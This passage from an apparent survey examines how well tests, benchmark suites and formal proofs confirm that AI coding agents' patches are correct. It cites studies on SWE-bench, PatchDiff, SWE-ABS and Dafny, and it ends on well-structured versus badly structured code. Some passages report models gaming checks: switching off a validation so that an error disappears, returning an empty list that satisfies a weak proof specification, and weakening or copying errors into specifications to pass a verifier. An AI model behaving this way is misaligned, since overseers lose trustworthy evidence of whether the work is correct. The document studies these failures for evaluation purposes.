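Benchmarks offer a better standard than the old version because they include a fix that the project's developers wrote. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed.

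A tool called PatchDiff then used a model to write tests meant to pass on either the agent's patch or the developers' fix but fail on the other. It found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and the full test suites had missed most of these cases.

In one case, the mathematics library SymPy rejected valid points because its check for imaginary coordinates was faulty. The developers repaired the check, while the agent switched it off in the situation described in the bug report. Both edits removed the error, but the agent's version also accepted invalid points. PatchDiff exposed this flaw by creating an invalid point.

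A difference isn't always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 definitely wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the task description didn't make clear what the program should do. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, but the true share could be higher if many of the undecided ones were wrong.

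*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports much higher rates from two model judges that read patches instead of running them. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 66% of accepted patches functionally inconsistent with the reference solution, and GPT-5 mini labeled 62%. About 20% lacked something the reference included. The patches differ from those in the PatchDiff study, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The judges may also have counted trivial differences, and PatchDiff's tests may have missed important ones.

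*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used reference solutions to strengthen the benchmark's tests. A model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't run. It also invented plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches by 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

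Some of the new tests were too strict at first. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers found tests tied to details of the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. The reliability of the 2,184 rejections still depends on whether the new tests' expected results are correct.

A test suite can fail on the original buggy code and pass on the reference solution, as it should, but still accept other wrong patches or reject correct ones. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks to measure both kinds of error. Even a suite that rejects no correct patches can't prove that the patches it accepts are right. *Decided or Open?* (2026) therefore treats a score that counts every patch without a known fault as correct as an upper limit, because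 further valid evidence of faults can only lower it.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input that a specification allows, instead of a sample. A programmer or model writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code satisfies it. For `fee`, the specification could be

price = (5 + *s* − *d*) × *k*,

where *s* is 8 for a heavy parcel and otherwise 0, *d* is 3 for a member and otherwise 0, and *k* is 2 for express delivery and otherwise 1. No valid proof exists for the faulty function, because the formula gives 20 where the code returns 23. But with the specification "price ≥ 0", the verifier would accept the same function.

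AI has made it practical to prove properties of much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs can't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion.

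These guarantees are strong, but the faulty `fee` would satisfy them because a wrong price doesn't cause a crash, unless a test program contained an assertion about the price. Proof can also establish that results are correct if a detailed standard exists. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude proved that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its published standard. The project also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

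*SWE-Proof* (2026) brings proof closer to ordinary programming work by providing formal specifications, solutions and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its specifications come with the benchmark, but in a new project someone still has to make sure that the specification matches what users need.

### Specifications that are too weak

A verifier can accept a program without checking that its result is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system in which a model writes programs for the verifier Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the required result. Dafny checked other things about them, such as that they would finish, so 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct. The model wasn't cheating, since the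 example in its prompt had no postcondition either.

Requiring a postcondition doesn't ensure that a program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of the accepted programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, a function that always returns 0 passes.

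Models do exploit gaps in specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The task's specification requires that a number is in the result exactly when it is both in the input and occurs once in the result. A model wrote a program that returns an empty list. Both sides of the condition are then false for every number, so the condition holds for any input, and the proof checker accepted the program.

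Trivial specifications, which any code would satisfy, seem to be rarer than ones that are too weak. Of 115 failures analysed in *Re:Form* (2025), 60 involved specifications that were too weak and 4 involved trivial ones. In the other 51, the verifier couldn't prove the specification.

A model can also copy a program's mistake into its specification, just as it can copy a wrong result into a test. For the faulty `fee`, it might write

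price = (5 + *s*) × *k* − *d*,

which the verifier would accept. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for incorrect programs. The verifier usually rejected the programs. When it accepted one, the specification had more often followed the program's error than merely been too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 and 12 in one part of the experiment and 21 and 13 in another.

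Some evidence suggests that models weaken specifications to pass verification. In *TrustedCode* (2026), a model that couldn't express or prove a complex postcondition fell back on the simplest available specification. This fits the definition of metric gaming, because the program passes the verifier without being any more correct. A team can prevent this by having someone other than the agent write the specification and blocking the agent from editing it, or by reviewing every change.

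### Poor structure in code that works

None of these checks detects poor structure in code that behaves correctly. The following version of `fee` returns the right price for every parcel.

```python
def fee(weight, express, member):
    if weight > 10 and express and member:
        return 20
    if weight > 10 and express:
        return 26
    if weight > 10 and member:
        return 10
    if weight > 10:
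        return 13
    if express and member:
        return 4
    if express:
        return 10
    if member:
        return 2
    return 5
```

The function passes correct held-out and metamorphic tests, matches a correct reference solution on every input, and satisfies the full formal specification. But if the base price rises from 5 to 6, a developer has to work out and change all eight numbers. Its cyclomatic complexity, counting each "and", is 13, compared with 4 for the original, so a limit of 10 would flag it even though every semantic check accepts it.

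Semantic checks can detect structure only when it affects what they measure. Tanaka and colleagues counted a program as faulty if it ran for more than 15 seconds, so they could catch an inefficient design. *AgenticTyper*'s comparison would flag a rewrite of `fee` whether it was good or bad. By design, Sion and April's tests from the specification don't depend on how the code is written.

Semantic checks also miss deleted assertions and new suppressions, because these don't change the program's behaviour. The closest behavioural test of the code's structure is to ask for another change and see how well it goes, as Patel and colleagues did. That takes longer, and the result depends on which change comes next and who makes it.
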